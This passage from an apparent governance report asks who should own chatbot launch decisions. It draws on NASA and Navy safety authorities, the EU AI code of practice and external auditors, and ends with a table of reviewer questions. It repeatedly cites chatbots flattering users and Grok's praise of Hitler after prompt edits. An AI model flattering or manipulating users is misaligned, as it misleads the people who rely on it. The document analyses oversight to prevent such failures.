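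Evidence from other industries most strongly supports giving a separate safety team a veto. The board that investigated the Columbia space shuttle accident compared NASA with three organizations that had largely avoided accidents: the Navy's nuclear reactor program, its submarine safety program, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. In all three, the people who set and waived technical requirements were independent of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told Graham Warwick of FlightGlobal that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins". The board recommended that NASA set up a similar authority, which "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost", as NASA quotes the recommendation.

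The submarine program's control over waivers is the part most useful for chatbots. Managers could not relax a safety requirement without approval from both the body with final technical authority and the one that verified compliance. OpenAI's Model Spec already required the model not to flatter people. Launching HH amounted to waiving that requirement, but nobody had to request or sign a waiver. Under the Navy's rules, someone outside the product team would have had to approve it.

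The comparison has limits. The board picked organizations with good records and did not look for independent authorities that had failed. The Navy's reactors had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident, but the Navy also trained its staff relentlessly, and its program director served at least eight years. Heidecke ran safety systems at OpenAI for two years. An engineer can measure whether a weld holds, but the clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI often disagreed about which were acceptable.

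A veto can also fail while it remains in force if the team sees only what product staff choose to show it, or if its remit is too narrow, as OpenAI's blocking tests were for HH. The warning signs are that the team never uses its veto, or that it uses the veto often but executives keep overriding it. The Columbia board warned that extra layers of protection add complexity and are not always the best choice.

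The last internal arrangement is to have one named person own each launch. That person receives the test results and written objections, decides, signs, and explains the decision if it goes wrong. This addresses a complaint about the three lines of defense that Schuett quotes: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He also advises against splitting final responsibility between executives, because doing so tends to dilute it.

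A named owner may end up as a scapegoat with no real power to delay a launch. The owner may also have a bonus that depends on release dates, or too many launches to read the objections. An approval that arrives minutes after the test results, or that doesn't mention a doubt several colleagues shared, would be a sign of these problems. Somebody would also have to own the live system, since a launch owner would not have helped with Grok's failures in 2025, all of which xAI attributed to changes between launches.

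None of the four options is good enough alone, but three of them would work well together. Behavior specialists in post-training would catch faults early, and a named owner would have to answer the specialists' objections in writing. Someone whose budget and promotion don't depend on research or product would have the power to delay a launch.

An objection could put a temporary hold on a launch instead of vetoing it, because an update, unlike a shuttle's re-entry, can be reversed. The drawback is lost time. If any written objection could delay a launch by five working days, a company that makes 30 updates a year would lose about 52 working days at the rate of objections in the invented example about vibe checks. After each hold, the owner would decide whether to launch and record the reason.

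Research on companies can't settle whether such a scheme would work. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% reported that their organizations followed the three lines of defense, but he found no high-quality studies of whether the framework reduces risk. Studies of internal audit alone are more encouraging, but one of those he describes covered 37 companies and relied on managers' impressions.

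### What the EU's code asks companies to assign

The European Union has a more formal answer to who should own model behavior. Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which the European Commission calls a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, has a safety and security chapter that covers only the most advanced models. The chapter is dated July 10, 2025, two days after Grok praised Hitler. Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

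Signatories commit to assigning four responsibilities for "systemic risk", the large-scale danger that the chapter is meant to control. In the arrangement the code describes, a board committee oversees the work. Executives who run research or product own the risks and delegate parts of the job to their managers. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or product. An internal auditor or similar officer assures the board that the whole system works. Companies can fulfil the commitment in other ways, but those that follow this arrangement are presumed to comply.

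The people who build the product keep ownership, and the monitor provides independence. The Columbia board went further by proposing a technical authority that would own the requirements.

OpenAI's arrangement since July 2026 does not obviously match the EU model. Glaese runs research and safety together and reports to the chief research officer, so neither Glaese nor the chief research officer could be the independent monitor. OpenAI may have given that role to someone else. Signatories must describe how they allocate responsibility in an unredacted document sent to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may know who has the role even though the public doesn't.

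All this applies only to systemic risks, and flattery is probably not one. The code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The last means enabling the "strategic distortion" of people's beliefs or behavior through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Flattery caused by a badly weighted reward is not strategic, so HH would probably fall outside the definition. A political slant comes closer if someone deliberately imposes it on a chatbot with millions of users, but not if it is accidental.

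Signatories must also consider a longer list of possible risks. It includes risks to public mental health, which cover the worst effects of flattery, and risks to democratic processes, which cover political slant. It also includes discrimination, hateful content, and sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, so the list covers at least part of every case in the table.

However, a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the European market and can spread at scale. ChatGPT's flattery did spread at scale, but Williams and colleagues produced manipulative behavior in a small model, so a company could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced ones. A signatory therefore has to consider flattery but may decide that it isn't systemic, in which case the code doesn't require anyone to own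 it.

The reporting rules would be useful if a company accepted the risk as systemic. Before releasing a model, the company must explain to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead, which OpenAI has never fully explained for HH. It must also describe how the model should behave and provide the system prompt. After a serious incident, it must analyze the root cause, including the inputs involved and any way someone got around its safeguards. xAI would have had to give the regulator the wording of the May edit.

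Alan Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that companies have to give the AI Office the system prompts of all their own products that use the model. He points out that Grok 4's chat prompt told the model to take a non-partisan view of certain political questions, while its prompt for developers did not. His brief is one researcher's reading and not legal advice. Under that reading, the AI Office would have the prompt for each of xAI's products, but those prompts would not reveal a code update like that of July 7, which added text from elsewhere.

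Chan also thinks the description of intended behavior only needs to cover what matters significantly for systemic risk. That leaves the same gap, since a company that doesn't count flattery as a systemic risk could leave it out of the description too.

Timing limits the code further. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, a group that includes GPT-4o and Grok 4.

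### Evaluators and auditors from outside

Outsiders, whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch, can also check a company's decisions about model behavior directly. The Aerospace Corporation follows each rocket from its design to a review after the flight, and sends the Air Force a letter confirming that the rocket is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for rockets launched under this system, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector. Military and commercial launches differ in other ways, so this system may explain only part of the gap.

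Schuett notes that external auditors of AI companies may lack important context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information, and that an audit usually covers one moment. Yearly audits are particularly ill-suited to a chatbot whose prompt can change at any time. Signs of failure are that the company redacted the outsiders' findings, as METR says OpenAI did during its pilot, or that the outsiders tested a different version from the one people use.

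The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, unless they can't find suitable evaluators or the model is about as safe as an earlier one they have already assessed. OpenAI expected HH to be a subtle update, so it would probably have claimed the second exemption had the code applied.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

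The best guide to what the evaluators might look for is *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal from that June by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to The Decoder, he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model. If the September commitments have the same scope, the evaluators won't be asked to look for flattery or political slant, though they might still notice either one.

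The accord's auditors could be more useful, because auditors of internal controls check who approves what. But they would examine the approval of a chatbot's personality only if the company treats that approval as one of its controls. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU code, includes a section on who is responsible for risk. It is written for a developer worried about catastrophic risks, so a company could copy it and still have nobody responsible for whether its chatbot flatters users.

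### Questions for an outside reviewer

A regulator, auditor or board member could ask any company that runs a chatbot the questions below. The reviewer should choose which release to ask about, preferably a minor one, because the company would offer its best-documented launch. The documents should date from before any trouble became public, because later ones may only record how the company chose to explain itself. Some documents would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so a company can reasonably show those only to an auditor. It should still be able to tell the public that they exist and who signed them.

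| Question | Document that would answer it | Case where the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What should the chatbot do here, and who decided? | A dated specification, with its exceptions | Gemini's historical images |
| Which rewards changed, and who tested them together? | The training change log and the test of the merged reward | GPT-4o's thumbs signal |
| Which scores stop a launch? | A list of pass marks, written before the results came in | GPT-5.1 Instant |
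| Who objected, and what did the approver reply? | The signed launch record, with the objections attached | HH |
| Did users get the version that reviewers tested? | Saved copies of the full text the model received, in testing and live | Grok's July 7 update |
| Who can change live instructions alone? | The access list and the log of emergency exceptions | Grok's May edit |
| Who can switch a feature off at night without asking? | The on-call instructions and the record of their last use | Grok's 16 hours in July |
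| Do the owner's requests go through the same review? | The change log, with the name of whoever asked for each edit | Grok's July 4 weekend |
| Who sets the reviewers' budget and judges their work? | The budget and the criteria for promotion | OpenAI's merger of safety and research |
| What could outside evaluators not see or publish? | Their contract and a list of redactions | METR's pilot at OpenAI |
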